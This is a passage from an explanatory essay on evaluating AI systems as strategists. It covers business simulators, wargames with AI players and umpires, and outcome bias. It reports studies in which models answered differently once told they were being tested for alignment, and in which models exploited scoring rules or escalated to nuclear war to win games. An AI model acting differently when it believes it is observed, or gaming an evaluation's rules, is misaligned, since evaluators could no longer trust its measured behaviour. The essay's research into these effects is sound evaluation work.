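In each of these three simulations, a program that uses no language model beat most of the AI systems. The program in CEO-Bench sets fixed prices, targets a single group of customers and spends fixed sums on advertising and product development. It finished with $15.76 million, compared with $12.6 million for the best run by any model.

This comparison favors the program. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it on the seed they used for the models and reported the best one, so it was selected for its success in that market. The program also looks up the best advertising channel in the simulator's table. The models can't see that table, so they have to spend money on channels to find out which ones work.

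Business Arena is the fairer comparison, because its programs use only information that the models can get. The best program updates its estimate of demand for each product as sales come in, and uses it to decide what to stock and what to charge. It reached $436,195, more than twice the best model's average. But Pan and colleagues built both the simulator and the programs, so knowing how the market works may have helped them write a good strategy, even though the programs don't have access to the hidden numbers. In CEO Arena, Yan and colleagues chose a fixed set of rules by searching through 75 simulated worlds, and it finished fourth, ahead of five of the eight models.

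The programs' results show that these models played far below the best possible level. Chen and colleagues give a rough accounting estimate that a company in their simulation could earn at most around $2.2 billion, which nobody has achieved. The programs' results don't show how well the best human strategists would do, because an expert with 500 simulated days and no knowledge of the rules might do better or worse than a program written by the simulator's designers. None of the three tests has reported results from human players. Adding them would be straightforward, since people and AI systems could face the same seeds with the same tools and information. An evaluator would have to recruit outstanding strategists and pay them enough to try hard, as the organisers of the Libratus poker match did.

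### Replacing one company at a time

A company's result depends on its rivals, and CEO Arena measures this directly. Yan and colleagues ran a market with all eight AI systems, then reran it with the rule-based company replacing each system in turn. Each rerun kept the same starting position and seed, but the other seven systems could react to the new rival. The researchers ran all nine line-ups with three seeds each, making 27 markets.

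The change in the replaced company's result shows what the AI system gained for itself. The changes in the other seven results show what it did to its rivals, and the sum of all eight changes shows the effect on the whole market. A trial of bakeries in one town would mix these effects together.

| Effect of using the AI system instead of the rules, average of three seeds | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
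|---|---|---|
| Its own company | +$116,000 | +$132,000 |
| The seven rivals together | +$350,000 | −$221,000 |
| The whole market | +$467,000 | −$90,000 |

Sol gained slightly more than Astra for its own company but took business from its rivals. Astra's rivals did better, mainly because they cut spending by more than their revenue fell. All three original markets lost money overall, so Astra's effect was a smaller total loss. A shareholder might choose Sol for its own company's gain, although Astra had the higher average score across all its markets. A government would prefer Astra. Three seeds are too few to be confident about either choice.

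Yan and colleagues also looked at how each AI system affected each of the others, 56 pairs in all, and described four of these effects as relatively stable. They used five observations per pair, three from different seeds and two from repeats of one seed, and counted an effect as stable if its average was larger than its standard deviation. If there were no real effects and the observations were independent, about 9 percent of pairs, or five of the 56, would pass this test by chance. The four they found are therefore weak evidence that any particular system helps or harms another.

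### Strategy games

Games such as Civilization and Diplomacy also involve rivals, long-term planning and clear rules, and people have played them for decades. A full game can take many hours but produce only one winner.

Researchers tested Pholus, an AI adviser for the board game Diplomacy, in twelve games with human players. In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power, negotiate in private and then move at the same time. A player of average skill wins about one game in seven. If advice doubled that to two in seven, it would take about 45 games to detect the improvement by counting wins. Twelve games can help show how people use advice, but they are too few to establish from wins that the adviser works.

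Diplomacy has the same problem as the trial of bakeries. Players compete for a fixed number of territories, so an adviser who helped all seven players equally would leave the average result unchanged.

CivBench, a test based on Civilization, scores a player's progress during the game because a win or a loss gives too little information. A game with hundreds of turns then yields hundreds of measurements, but these are not independent, since a player who is ahead on turn 200 is usually ahead on turn 201. A progress score also needs a reliable way of judging who is ahead. If it gave too much credit for territory, for example, it would favour players who expand too fast and lose later. Evaluators can check this by testing whether the score predicts the winners of games that they did not use to design it. They cannot run that check on a real country's grand strategy, which has no final result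 to predict.

### Forecasting what an action will do

Advice depends on forecasts of what would happen if someone took a given action, but in the real world an evaluator can score only the forecast for the action someone took. The US intelligence community's FOCUS programme therefore used simulations, so that it could score people's forecasts of what would have happened after a different decision.

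ForecastBench-Sim, released in June 2026, applies the idea to AI systems. It copies a saved game, makes a change in one copy, and lets both continue. A forecaster predicts what will happen with and without the change, and the evaluator can check both predictions, which the appliance firm's board could never do. The test also scores forecasts separately by time horizon, so evaluators can see how quickly accuracy falls without waiting years for the outcomes.

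A related proposal is to score each forecast against many reruns of the game. With only one outcome per question, an evaluator has to average Brier scores over many questions to reduce the effect of luck. Suppose the evaluator instead reruns the game 100 times from the same position with new seeds, and the event happens in 70 runs. The true probability is then very likely between 61 and 79 percent, so this single question shows that a forecaster who said 50 percent was clearly wrong and one who said 70 percent was about right. With one outcome per question, separating those two forecasters took about 130 questions.

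Rerunning a simulation would help judge even forecasts of rare events. If a coup happens in 3 of 100 reruns, someone who gave it a 3 percent chance deserves more credit than someone who said it was impossible. In the real world, both would usually look right because the coup usually wouldn't happen.

### Skill under the simulator's rules

The main objection to all these tests is that they measure how well a player does under the simulator's rules. Every simulator leaves things out and gets other things wrong, and a stronger player may win by exploiting the errors.

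CEO-Bench illustrates how rules shape strategy. It counts only cash on day 500, so a company's remaining customers and reputation add nothing to its final score. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol built a large customer base early and let it shrink to zero by day 420. Claude Opus 4.8 also lost all its customers partway through and still finished third. Few real owners would consider a software company with cash but no customers a success. Claude Fable 5, which came first, kept a smaller group of customers into the final week.

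CEO Arena similarly counts cash and the resale value of stock, but gives no value to capacity, know-how or unfinished projects. Back Bay Battery handles this problem better by including final-year sales of the new technology, but its ranking then depends on the weight chosen for those sales.

The more plans a player compares, the more the simulator's errors inflate the best-looking result. Suppose the true values of a firm's possible plans have a standard deviation of $10 million, and the simulator's estimate of each plan is off by a random error of the same size. A player who picks the best-looking of ten plans will, on average, see a result about $22 million better than a typical plan, but only half of that advantage is real. A player who picks from a thousand plans will see an advantage of about $46 million, of which $23 million is real. The second player's plan is about $12 million better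 than the first player's, but the simulator shows a gap of about $24 million.

The exaggeration would be worse if the errors were larger for unusual plans, which seems likely because designers base their rules on what ordinary firms have done. As with archives of past decisions, the evidence would be weakest for the unusual ideas that make a superhuman adviser valuable.

Designers can remove some errors they know about. Chen and colleagues avoided using a language model to play most other market participants. They point out that in Vending-Bench, an earlier simulation, a supplier played by a language model could reward an AI system for making unrealistic promises. Their simulated customers follow fixed formulas that compare price with quality. These formulas are harder to sway with promises, but they reduce a product to one number for quality, so no player can win by inventing a different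 kind of product.

Pan and colleagues looked for shortcuts by writing programs that behaved sensibly, neglected some part of the business or tried to cheat. For example, a program that priced products to cover all their costs finished with $144,069, one that charged extreme prices finished with $93,806, and one that sold close to cost finished with $35,697. The sensible approach did best in all five comparisons they highlight.

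Some of their other results are less reassuring. In a test of how to handle unexpected events, a program that checked the evidence before reacting finished with $103,301, compared with $103,106 for ignoring the events and $103,521 for always reacting. In a test of advertising, small experiments added $21.45 of net worth for each dollar spent, compared with $4.94 for careless spending. But the careless program spent almost six times as much, so it probably added about a third more in total. A model might therefore rank higher on this leaderboard by advertising carelessly.

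These checks can catch only shortcuts the designers think of. They also test whether the simulator rewards what its designers consider good business, and the designers could be wrong about that.

### Evidence that simulated skill carries over

Checking a simulator's predictions against real firms would answer the objection most directly. Realistic inputs also help, and Business Arena takes its prices and delivery times from real listings. But a simulator with accurate prices can still be wrong about how buyers and competitors respond when a shop changes its prices.

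A good check would therefore compare the simulator's predictions with the results of randomised trials. If a simulator of small businesses predicted the split between stronger and weaker firms in the Kenyan trial without access to the results, that would be some reason to trust it on similar advice. It would be a much weaker reason to trust it on a ten-year plan, because the trial lasted a few months.

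An AI system that wins by exploiting one simulator's errors should not also win in a simulator built by a different team, so agreement between the two would also be evidence against such exploitation. CEO-Bench and Business Arena tested nine of the same models.

| Model | Rank among the nine in CEO-Bench | Rank among the nine in Business Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 1 |
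| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5 | 3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 9 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.65, which suggests that the two tests measure something in common, but with only nine models the 95 percent interval runs from about 0 to 0.9. CEO Arena shares only a few models with either test, but Sol also did well there and DeepSeek V4 Pro again did badly.

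It is less clear that the common factor is strategic skill. Both tests require a model to write programs, search databases and keep useful notes over hundreds of steps. A model that is good at these tasks would do well in both tests even with no more strategic insight than the others. An evaluator could check for this by comparing the models on ordinary programming tasks and seeing whether the simulators still agree after adjusting for differences in programming ability. The simulators also share features that real markets might lack. Pan and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both cite CEO-Bench, and CEO Arena uses the same 500-day length, so any mistakes the designers share would not show up as disagreement between the simulators.

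The strongest evidence that a simulation measures real-world skill would be that systems ranking high in it also rank high in the real world. There is some evidence of this for forecasting, where AI systems' results in ForecastBench-Sim had a rank correlation of 0.43 with their results on real-world questions. This moderate correlation leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in one ranking unexplained by the other. Some of the gap may be noise, because two imperfect measurements of the same skill never agree completely. If each ranking had a reliability of 0.7, the expected correlation would be at most 0.7 even if the underlying skills were identical. But newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, which would produce some correlation whether or not the simulation tested anything relevant to world events.

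Yan and colleagues say they have not tested whether their results carry over to real firms. Small tests would be feasible. Andon Labs, which helped set up Anthropic's office shop, also runs Vending-Bench, so it could compare how the same models do in simulated and real shops. If the true correlation between simulated and real performance were 0.43, detecting it by the usual standards would take about 32 AI systems, each with a real record good enough to rank. A few dozen small shops could provide such records within a year. For decisions that take ten years to play out, the systems would be out of use long before their real records were available.

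## Wargames and crisis simulations

The designers of a simulated company can write a formula for how customers respond to a price, but nobody has one for how a government responds to a blockade. Armed forces have therefore spent two centuries playing out possible wars between teams of people, with a referee to decide what happens. Researchers now use AI systems as players, and sometimes as referees.

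### How a wargame works

A wargame is a model of warfare that uses no real forces, in which the players' decisions affect events and events affect their later decisions. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel 2006) takes this definition from the wargame designer Peter Perla. Rubel then headed the wargaming department at the US Naval War College.

The organisers write a scenario that sets out the dispute, the forces and the date. The players usually form one team for each side, and each team sees only what its side could plausibly know. In each turn, the teams announce what their forces will do, and an adjudicator, or umpire, decides what happens. The next turn starts from the result.

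Umpires can decide the outcomes of moves in several ways. Under rigid adjudication, tables and dice settle every move, as they did in the Prussian *Kriegsspiel* of the 1820s. Under free adjudication, an experienced umpire decides by judgment. By the 1870s many umpires had switched to this method because the tables were too slow. A semi-rigid umpire starts from the table's result and may change it. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) describes matrix games, in which players argue that their action should succeed and their opponents argue that it should fail. The referee then sets a probability and rolls dice.

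Whatever the method, the adjudicator decides whether a plan works in the game. Suppose a team has to carry an army across a strait in three crossings and needs half its ships to survive. If the umpire's table sets losses to the defender's missiles at 10 percent of the remaining ships on each crossing, 73 percent survive and the invasion succeeds. If the table sets losses at 40 percent, 22 percent survive and it fails. No invasion fleet has faced modern missiles in large numbers, so nobody knows which figure is closer, and the game can test the plan only as well as the table reflects real war.

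Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that the usual wargaming methods give unreliable results on new problems for which people have little experience or data, such as a regional nuclear war. He thinks one reason is that organisers treat adjudicators as impartial controllers when they are the dominant players.

### Three famous games

Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College played out a war against Japan more than a hundred times. In the early games, the American fleet often hurried across the Pacific to fight one decisive battle and arrived short of fuel and far from any repair yard. Later games moved towards a slow advance from island to island, much like the campaign the United States later fought. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, said after the war that nothing in it was a surprise except the kamikaze attacks.

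Nimitz overstated how well the games had anticipated the war, since the attack on Pearl Harbor and the Japanese night victory off Savo Island in 1942 both took the navy by surprise. No senior officer is known for overruling these games, but with so many played, some were likely to resemble the real war by chance. If each of a hundred different games had a 3 percent chance of resembling it, there would be about a 95 percent chance that at least one did. The lesson about fuel and repair yards has better support because officers could check it with a chart and the ships' fuel consumption.

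The Japanese games before the Battle of Midway are famous because an admiral overruled the umpire. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) recounts how the player commanding the American side sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. The umpire rolled two dice and awarded nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Admiral Ugaki, chief of staff of the Japanese fleet, thought this ludicrous and cut the hits to three, which kept the *Akagi* afloat. The *Kaga* sank but reappeared in a game about the next operation. A month later at Midway, American aircraft destroyed both ships and two other carriers.

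Ugaki had a point, though people usually tell this as the story of a warning ignored. The game's bombers were land-based B-17s, which didn't hit a single ship in the real battle. Dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage. But the roll was still a reason to ask whether the plan could work if the Americans struck first, and his mistake was to drop that question. The nine hits also came from a single roll. If the number of hits was simply the total of two ordinary dice, nine or more would come up 28 percent of the time.

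The real battle was also a single outcome, decided partly by chance. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 006* credits both luck and the squadron leader's judgment for the *Enterprise* dive-bombers finding the Japanese carriers, just as others arrived from the *Yorktown*. A companion piece, *H-006-1*, says that the battle could easily have gone the other way. Only one bomb hit the *Akagi*, and if she had survived it, her aircraft might have sunk all three American carriers. Ugaki's ruling would then look like sound judgment, although he would have made it with the same information.

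Millennium Challenge 2002 was a large American exercise that combined computer simulation with live forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans couldn't intercept them, and attacked first with missiles and small boats. In the simulation, the attack sank more than a dozen ships, including an aircraft carrier. The controllers refloated the fleet, continued the exercise and later restricted what Van Riper's forces could do. He gave up his command in protest. The official report acknowledged that these restrictions had in effect scripted an American victory.

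Refloating the ships was defensible, because the organisers had assembled thousands of people for a few weeks and had other things to test. But the eventual American victory was worthless as evidence. Van Riper's success is better evidence, though it was only one run, and its value depends on how well the simulation represented a fleet's defences against a mass attack. The American invasion of Iraq in March 2003 didn't settle the matter, because Iraq had almost no navy.

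Even a clean comparison with one real battle would provide little evidence of whether a wargaming method is sound. Suppose a sound method would match the real winner 60 percent of the time and a worthless one 50 percent. An evaluator who first thought sound and worthless equally likely would put the chance that the method is sound at 55 percent after a match and 44 percent after a mismatch.

### What wargamers use games for

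Professional wargamers mostly don't claim to predict wars. Rubel argues that a game can never truly predict a war, because thousands of accidents beyond any commander's control affect a real one. He calls the knowledge games produce "indicative". At best, a game shows what could happen and suggests links between causes and effects that the players had not seen.

He still considers games useful because some problems can't be studied with stricter methods. He draws on John Hanley's scale, which runs from engineering problems with known answers, through problems with known odds and problems in which rivals choose independently, to problems whose basic features nobody understands. War belongs mainly at the far end of that scale, where a loosely structured tool may be the only one available.

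Some lessons from games are firmer than others because participants can check them outside the game. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help in a disaster rather than wait for it to arrive. In another game, officers discovered that none of the armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. Participants could confirm the first finding by reading the rules and the second by reading the budgets, but they had no similar way to confirm who would have won.

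A badly run game can look the same as a good one. Rubel warns of "valid-looking garbage", as when an umpire looks up a result in the wrong table and every later decision rests on the mistake. CNA, a research centre that works for the US Navy, has studied how professional games fail. Its *Wargame Pathologies* describes a "hand wave", in which umpires lose track of their own assumptions and allow something the rules forbid. Sponsors who have paid for a large game have little reason to look for such errors. Rubel also notes that most games are played only once, so nobody learns how much the result would vary if the game were repeated.

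### AI systems as players

Language models made it easier to run the same simulated crisis many times. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) simulated two weeks of interaction among eight countries, all played by the same model in each run. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, and a separate model call described the consequences. All five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models more aggressive. The models in both studies are now long out of date, but the measures the studies introduced are still in use.

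Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the Rivera game with a small open model, Mistral-7B. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks or disarming to 60 for nuclear escalation. The average score was 6.37 at the original temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and 3.33 at a temperature near zero. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear actions, which had occurred about six times across the ten original games.

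Changing the temperature made the same model look about half as aggressive, though it added no new information about the crisis. The score also does not account for each country's goals, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, so a government that responded to an invasion by disarming would get the best possible score.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated 21 nuclear crises between two rival powers, using three AI models that newer versions have since replaced. Both sides moved at the same time each turn. Each announced an intention, then secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that suffered the accident knew it had happened.

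| Wins and losses against the other models | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

The overall ranking is weak evidence, because a player with an even chance in each game would win at least eight of twelve 19 percent of the time. The reversal under a deadline is more striking. If deadlines made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would have fallen in its eight deadline games only about 3 percent of the time. But no scenario was played both with and without a deadline, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

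The rules also determined what counted as winning. In two of its deadline games, GPT-5.2 chose extreme nuclear options on the final turn, accidents turned them into full strategic nuclear war, and the games ended in knockouts. A government that survived such a war probably would not call it a success, but an adviser trained to win this game could learn to recommend it.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the briefings from four exercises that American MBA students had already played. The exercises covered Taiwan, the Middle East, the Arctic and a wildfire. In each round, players chose one economic, one security and one political action from a fixed menu for each country or organisation. The models picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 percent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 percent of the time in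 the second, which only three of the exercises had.

Each menu held three to six options, so random choices would match the students' 17 to 33 percent of the time, and second-round agreement was close to that. The students heard and discussed the first-round results before choosing again, whereas the published prompt asks a model for both rounds in a single answer. If the models never learned those results, that could explain some of the fall in agreement.

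Solopova and colleagues say that agreement with the students is not the same as good strategy. A model that copied the students exactly would score 100 percent while being no better than they were, and a model with better judgment would lose points wherever the students were wrong. Only one group of students played each country, so nobody knows how often a second group would have agreed with the first.

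None of the three measures shows whether a decision was correct, because nobody knows how the real crisis would have ended under each option. Each turn in a game also depends on the turns before it, so Payne's 329 turns amount to 21 results, one per game.

### Answers that change under test

Even a perfect measure of an adviser's strategic judgment in a game is useful only if the adviser behaves the same way outside it. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) tested whether language models behave consistently in this way. He asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied five features, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, each set to high or low. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times, then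 did so again with one added sentence telling it that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, with declines in all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest influence on the ratings of 17 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest influence for 12 models with it. The shift happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success. The change in the weight on civilian victims was too small to distinguish from zero.

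The experiment measured stated willingness, and neither set of answers is correct, because a ruler who knows only that the chance of success is "high" and the economic cost "low" doesn't have enough information to decide on a war. Chupilkin points out that the result also doesn't show that the models were deceiving anyone. A human adviser who heard that an ethics committee would read her report might also write more about civilians.

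It does create a problem for certification. Two sets of advice on identical facts can't both represent what a client would receive, and a client would want a record of how the adviser performs in real use. Evaluators can run each test with and without an announcement, as Chupilkin did. It is harder to remove every other sign that a scenario is artificial, and a wargame contains many of them.

### Thousands of games

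A human wargame can occupy dozens of officers for a week. If AI systems played every side and another AI system ruled on the moves, an evaluator could run the same crisis ten thousand times. Rubel would not call this a wargame, since he thinks a wargame needs human players, but it would show how much the result varies from one run to the next.

As with simulated companies, repetition averages out only the luck inside the simulation. If the umpire model overstates the effect of air power, ten thousand games will give a precise but wrong answer. The players can also share an error. In Payne's 21 crises, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. A planner who used thousands of such games to estimate how often a blockade makes an opponent give way would conclude that it never does, but the Soviet Union gave way during one in 1962, when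 it took its missiles out of Cuba.

Using models from several developers would help if they made different mistakes, but the evidence that they do is mixed. In the student exercises, models agreed with one another slightly more than they did with people, and explanations from all six leaned towards stability and cooperation. Payne's models behaved in almost the opposite way, so a game's design may affect its results more than the choice of model does.

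Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how consistent AI umpires are. He took 378 actions from nine games of a scripted exercise about an AI security incident, in which players stated their odds of success for each action and a 20-sided die decided the result. He kept the actions and die rolls fixed and changed only the umpire. In one case, a player claimed a 60 percent chance and rolled a 10. The rulebook required a 9 and added 2 to the roll for the strength of the player's case, so the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro set the target by its own judgment, it required a 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

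| How the umpire decides | Results that change when the same AI rules again | Results that change when the other AI replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI adjusts the rulebook's number | 2.9% (Opus 5), 6.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 7.7% |
| The AI sets the number itself | 15.9% (Opus 5), 13.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 17.5% |

When an AI umpire was given a free hand, its rulings differed between runs almost as often as they differed from those of a rival developer's model. Epstein scripted the players' moves, so a changed ruling couldn't affect what they did next, whereas in a live game it would. Each of these games had 42 actions. If each ruling had about a 15 percent chance of changing on a second run, independently of the others, virtually every game would have at least one different ruling. Even at 3 percent, about 70 percent of games would.

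A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, changing 24 failures to successes and 16 successes to failures. Most of these reversals are invisible in the overall success rate, because the number of successes rose by only 8. The umpires could say they weren't sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. The panel was also no more likely to reverse the rulebook on actions where its members disagreed widely.

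Some of the exercise's conclusions depended less on the choice of umpire than others. The conclusion that the players would adopt a condition on releasing future AI agents rested on 190 rulings and held in all nine games on every umpire's first run. The conclusion that a new generation of agents would resume its predecessors' work rested on 15 rulings. It held in six games under the rulebook and in six to nine under the AI umpires.

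Epstein cautions that stable rulings may not be right. The rulebook produces the same ruling every time, but it bases the target on the player's own estimate, so an overconfident player gets an easier roll.

### Borrowing from umpires to grade AI

Epstein's larger proposal is that AI developers should publish an adjudication statement with their evaluations, covering how far the grader may depart from its scoring guide, which model and software did the grading, how often the same grader changes its ruling on a second run, and how many rulings each conclusion rests on. When one AI system grades a plan written by another, there is usually no correct answer to check against, and the grader acts as an umpire. Yet developers often describe the system under test in detail and the grader in only a sentence.

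He also suggests splitting the score so that a program marks whatever it can check, such as whether the system kept to its budget. If the AI grader controls only 15 percent of the points, replacing it can change the total by at most that much, though this could still reorder systems with similar scores.

A statement of this kind would be useful if a developer claimed that its system had beaten leading strategists in wargames. Readers could see whether the victory depended on two hundred rulings or on five, and whether the same umpire would rule the same way again. But so far Epstein has tested the idea on one exercise with two main AI umpires, and he has not yet shown that the same holds for grading ordinary AI work. He also runs a consultancy that designs wargames and could profit if others adopt these practices.

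He plans to have two experienced wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI umpires' decisions. He describes this as the only test of which rulings are right, but it would again measure agreement, in this case between the AI umpires and experienced people.

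## Judging the reasoning instead of the result

A board can examine the reasoning behind a recommendation as soon as it arrives, years before the results are known. This also keeps luck out of the judgment, because the reasoning is the same whether growth or a price war follows. But this approach only works if the people judging can tell good reasoning from bad and do not already know the outcome.

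### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Decision analysts, who advise people on choices under uncertainty, judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who called a decision a bet whose quality depends on the stakes and the odds. Betts judged gambles in war the same way.

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be fair evidence about a decision. After a disaster, a judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew may reasonably suspect that someone ignored a warning. People can also learn the odds from the outcomes of a series of similar decisions, as they can gradually learn how many cards in an unfamiliar deck are red by drawing from it. But if the judge already knows the odds and everything else the decision-maker knew, the outcome adds no evidence, and marking the decision down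 because of it is outcome bias.

In one experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short accounts of medical decisions and rated the quality of the thinking in each from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. In one account, a man of 55 with chest pain could have a heart operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. If 70 is the life expectancy of those who survive the operation, it adds 0.92 × 15 − 10 = 3.8 years on average. Each student rated two versions of this account, placed well apart in the list, which differed only in whether the operation succeeded or the man died.

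| Decision | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses heart surgery | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses heart surgery | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician chooses liver surgery | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Patient chooses liver surgery | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Physician picks one of two equally good tests, which indicates disease A | −0.07 | −1.30 |
| Physician picks one of two equally good tests, which indicates disease B | −0.22 | −1.35 |
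| Physician orders a test too inaccurate to be useful | 1.15 | 1.20 |

Baron and Hershey's students rated decisions 0.70 points higher on average after a success than after a failure. They rated the success higher in 44 percent of the 140 pairs and the failure higher in 9 percent. The rest were ties, and many students said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer. In other experiments in the series, people thought better of a gamble when the option the gambler had rejected did badly. When Baron and Hershey asked participants whether outcomes should count, they said no.

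The original study had only twenty students, but the result has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) registered their plan in advance and repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The gap between the groups was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read about a success would give a higher mark than one who read about a failure 71 to 78 percent of the time. The gap was 0.64 even among people who said outcomes should not count, though with a wide margin of error.

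An evaluator can avoid this bias by having judges rate the advice before anyone knows the result. That is harder with past decisions. Baron and Hershey cite a 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff in which people who had been told an outcome overestimated how likely it would have seemed to others. Betts described the same problem in judging Britain's choice in 1940, and an AI system that has read the histories would face it too.

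Marking advice before the result is known still leaves part of it unchecked. A judge reading the case for entering the market can check the tariff, the arithmetic and whether the adviser considered licensing the product instead. She can also work out that entry pays if the chance of growth is above 47 percent. But she may not be able to tell from the written reasoning whether that chance is 70 percent, as the adviser claims, or 40 percent.

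### Agreement between experts

In *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of short essays by seven researchers, Felipe Csaszar reports on a 2024 study he ran with two colleagues. Experienced investors on average preferred business plans written by a language model to plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up accelerator. Investors judge plans for a living, so their preferences are better evidence than those of people without that experience. But the study shows only which plans appealed to investors, because nobody started the model's businesses to see which would make money.

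The same limit applies when researchers ask a model to rate plans and compare its ratings with investors'. Suppose the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.5, and investors' ratings have a correlation of 0.2 with eventual success. The correlation between the model's ratings and success must then lie within

0.5 × 0.2 ± √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.2²))

which runs from −0.75 to 0.95. The extremes are unlikely, but agreement with the investors rules out almost nothing. The model and the investors might both be recognising sound businesses, or both be responding to confident prose.

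Agreement among experts may even be a bad sign. Teppo Felin, another of the seven, cites Luca Gius's 2025 study of start-up competitions, which found that disagreement among the judges was the best predictor of success. Felin takes this as a sign that valuable ideas look wrong to many people. A more mundane explanation is that judges disagree most about risky ventures, which produce more of the very large successes. Either way, scoring advice by how many experts endorsed it would penalise some of the best advice.

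Felin also cites research by Maxime Bonelli on venture capitalists who adopted machine-learning tools. These investors shifted towards start-ups that resembled past successes and became less likely to back the rare ventures that grew huge. A grader trained to reproduce experts' past ratings could have the same bias.

Karim Lakhani, who runs field trials of AI at Harvard, replies that human experts set a low standard. He cites a study of dental X-rays in which experienced dentists missed about 49 percent of the disease present. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection from AI, but a board choosing between two strategists has no confirmed diagnosis to check their advice against.

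### Advice from above the judge's level

Suppose a judge is right about 60 percent of hard choices between two options, a leading human strategist about 65 percent, and an AI system about 80 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, the strategist and the system will disagree on 41 percent of choices, and the system will be right in 68 percent of those. If the judge backs whichever recommendation matches her own view, she will back the system in only 54 percent of the disagreements.

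If the right answers were known, about 44 disagreements would be enough to show, by the usual standards, that the system was better than the strategist. With only the judge's verdicts, it would take about 1,150.

The judge's verdicts are less reliable if she makes the same mistakes as the strategist, which is likely if they trained at the same schools on the same cases. Suppose she is right only 40 percent of the time when the strategist is wrong. She would then back the system in about 37 percent of disagreements, and her verdicts would rank the strategist first even though he is the weaker adviser.

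A judge who hears the arguments can do better than one who relies only on her own opinion, as the weaker grandmasters did when someone led them through Kasparov's idea. But an argument for staying out of a market has fewer steps she can check than an argument for a chess move. It may end in a claim about how a rival's chief executive will react, which she can judge only by whether it convinces her.

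Finding advice convincing is poor evidence that it is true. James Evans, a sociologist who took part in the conference, describes experiments in which people received a single credible-sounding recommendation from an AI system. They adopted it with little thought and felt confident, but were bad at telling true information from false. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, adds that the explanations language models give for their answers are fragile. Several of the studies she cites suggest that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. If so, a judge could approve the stated reasoning and learn little about how the model will produce its next recommendation.

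Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, examines what happens inside a firm when people don't follow the adviser's reasons. In his model a strategist without formal authority announces a recommendation, and the manager responsible either adopts it or makes her own choice. The chance that the decision is right is

f × a + (1 − f) × m

where f is the chance that the manager follows the advice, a is the chance that the adviser is right and m is the chance that the manager is right. In Gans's example of entering a new market, managers follow the AI strategist 40 percent of the time and the human strategist 80 percent of the time. The AI is right 70 percent of the time, the human 80 percent and the manager 60 percent. The firm therefore makes the right decision 64 percent of the time with the AI and 76 percent with the human.

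If the AI is the better strategist and is right 90 percent of the time, the firm's figure rises only to 72 percent, still below the figure with the human adviser. Anyone comparing the two firms' results would pick the wrong adviser, even with enough decisions to rule out luck.

Gans invented these numbers. His working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it assumes from the outset that AI strategists lack credibility where data are scarce. The formula assumes that managers reject good advice as often as bad, which is too pessimistic if they have any judgment. It also treats a strategist's confidence as its real chance of being right, so an overconfident system would count as accurate.

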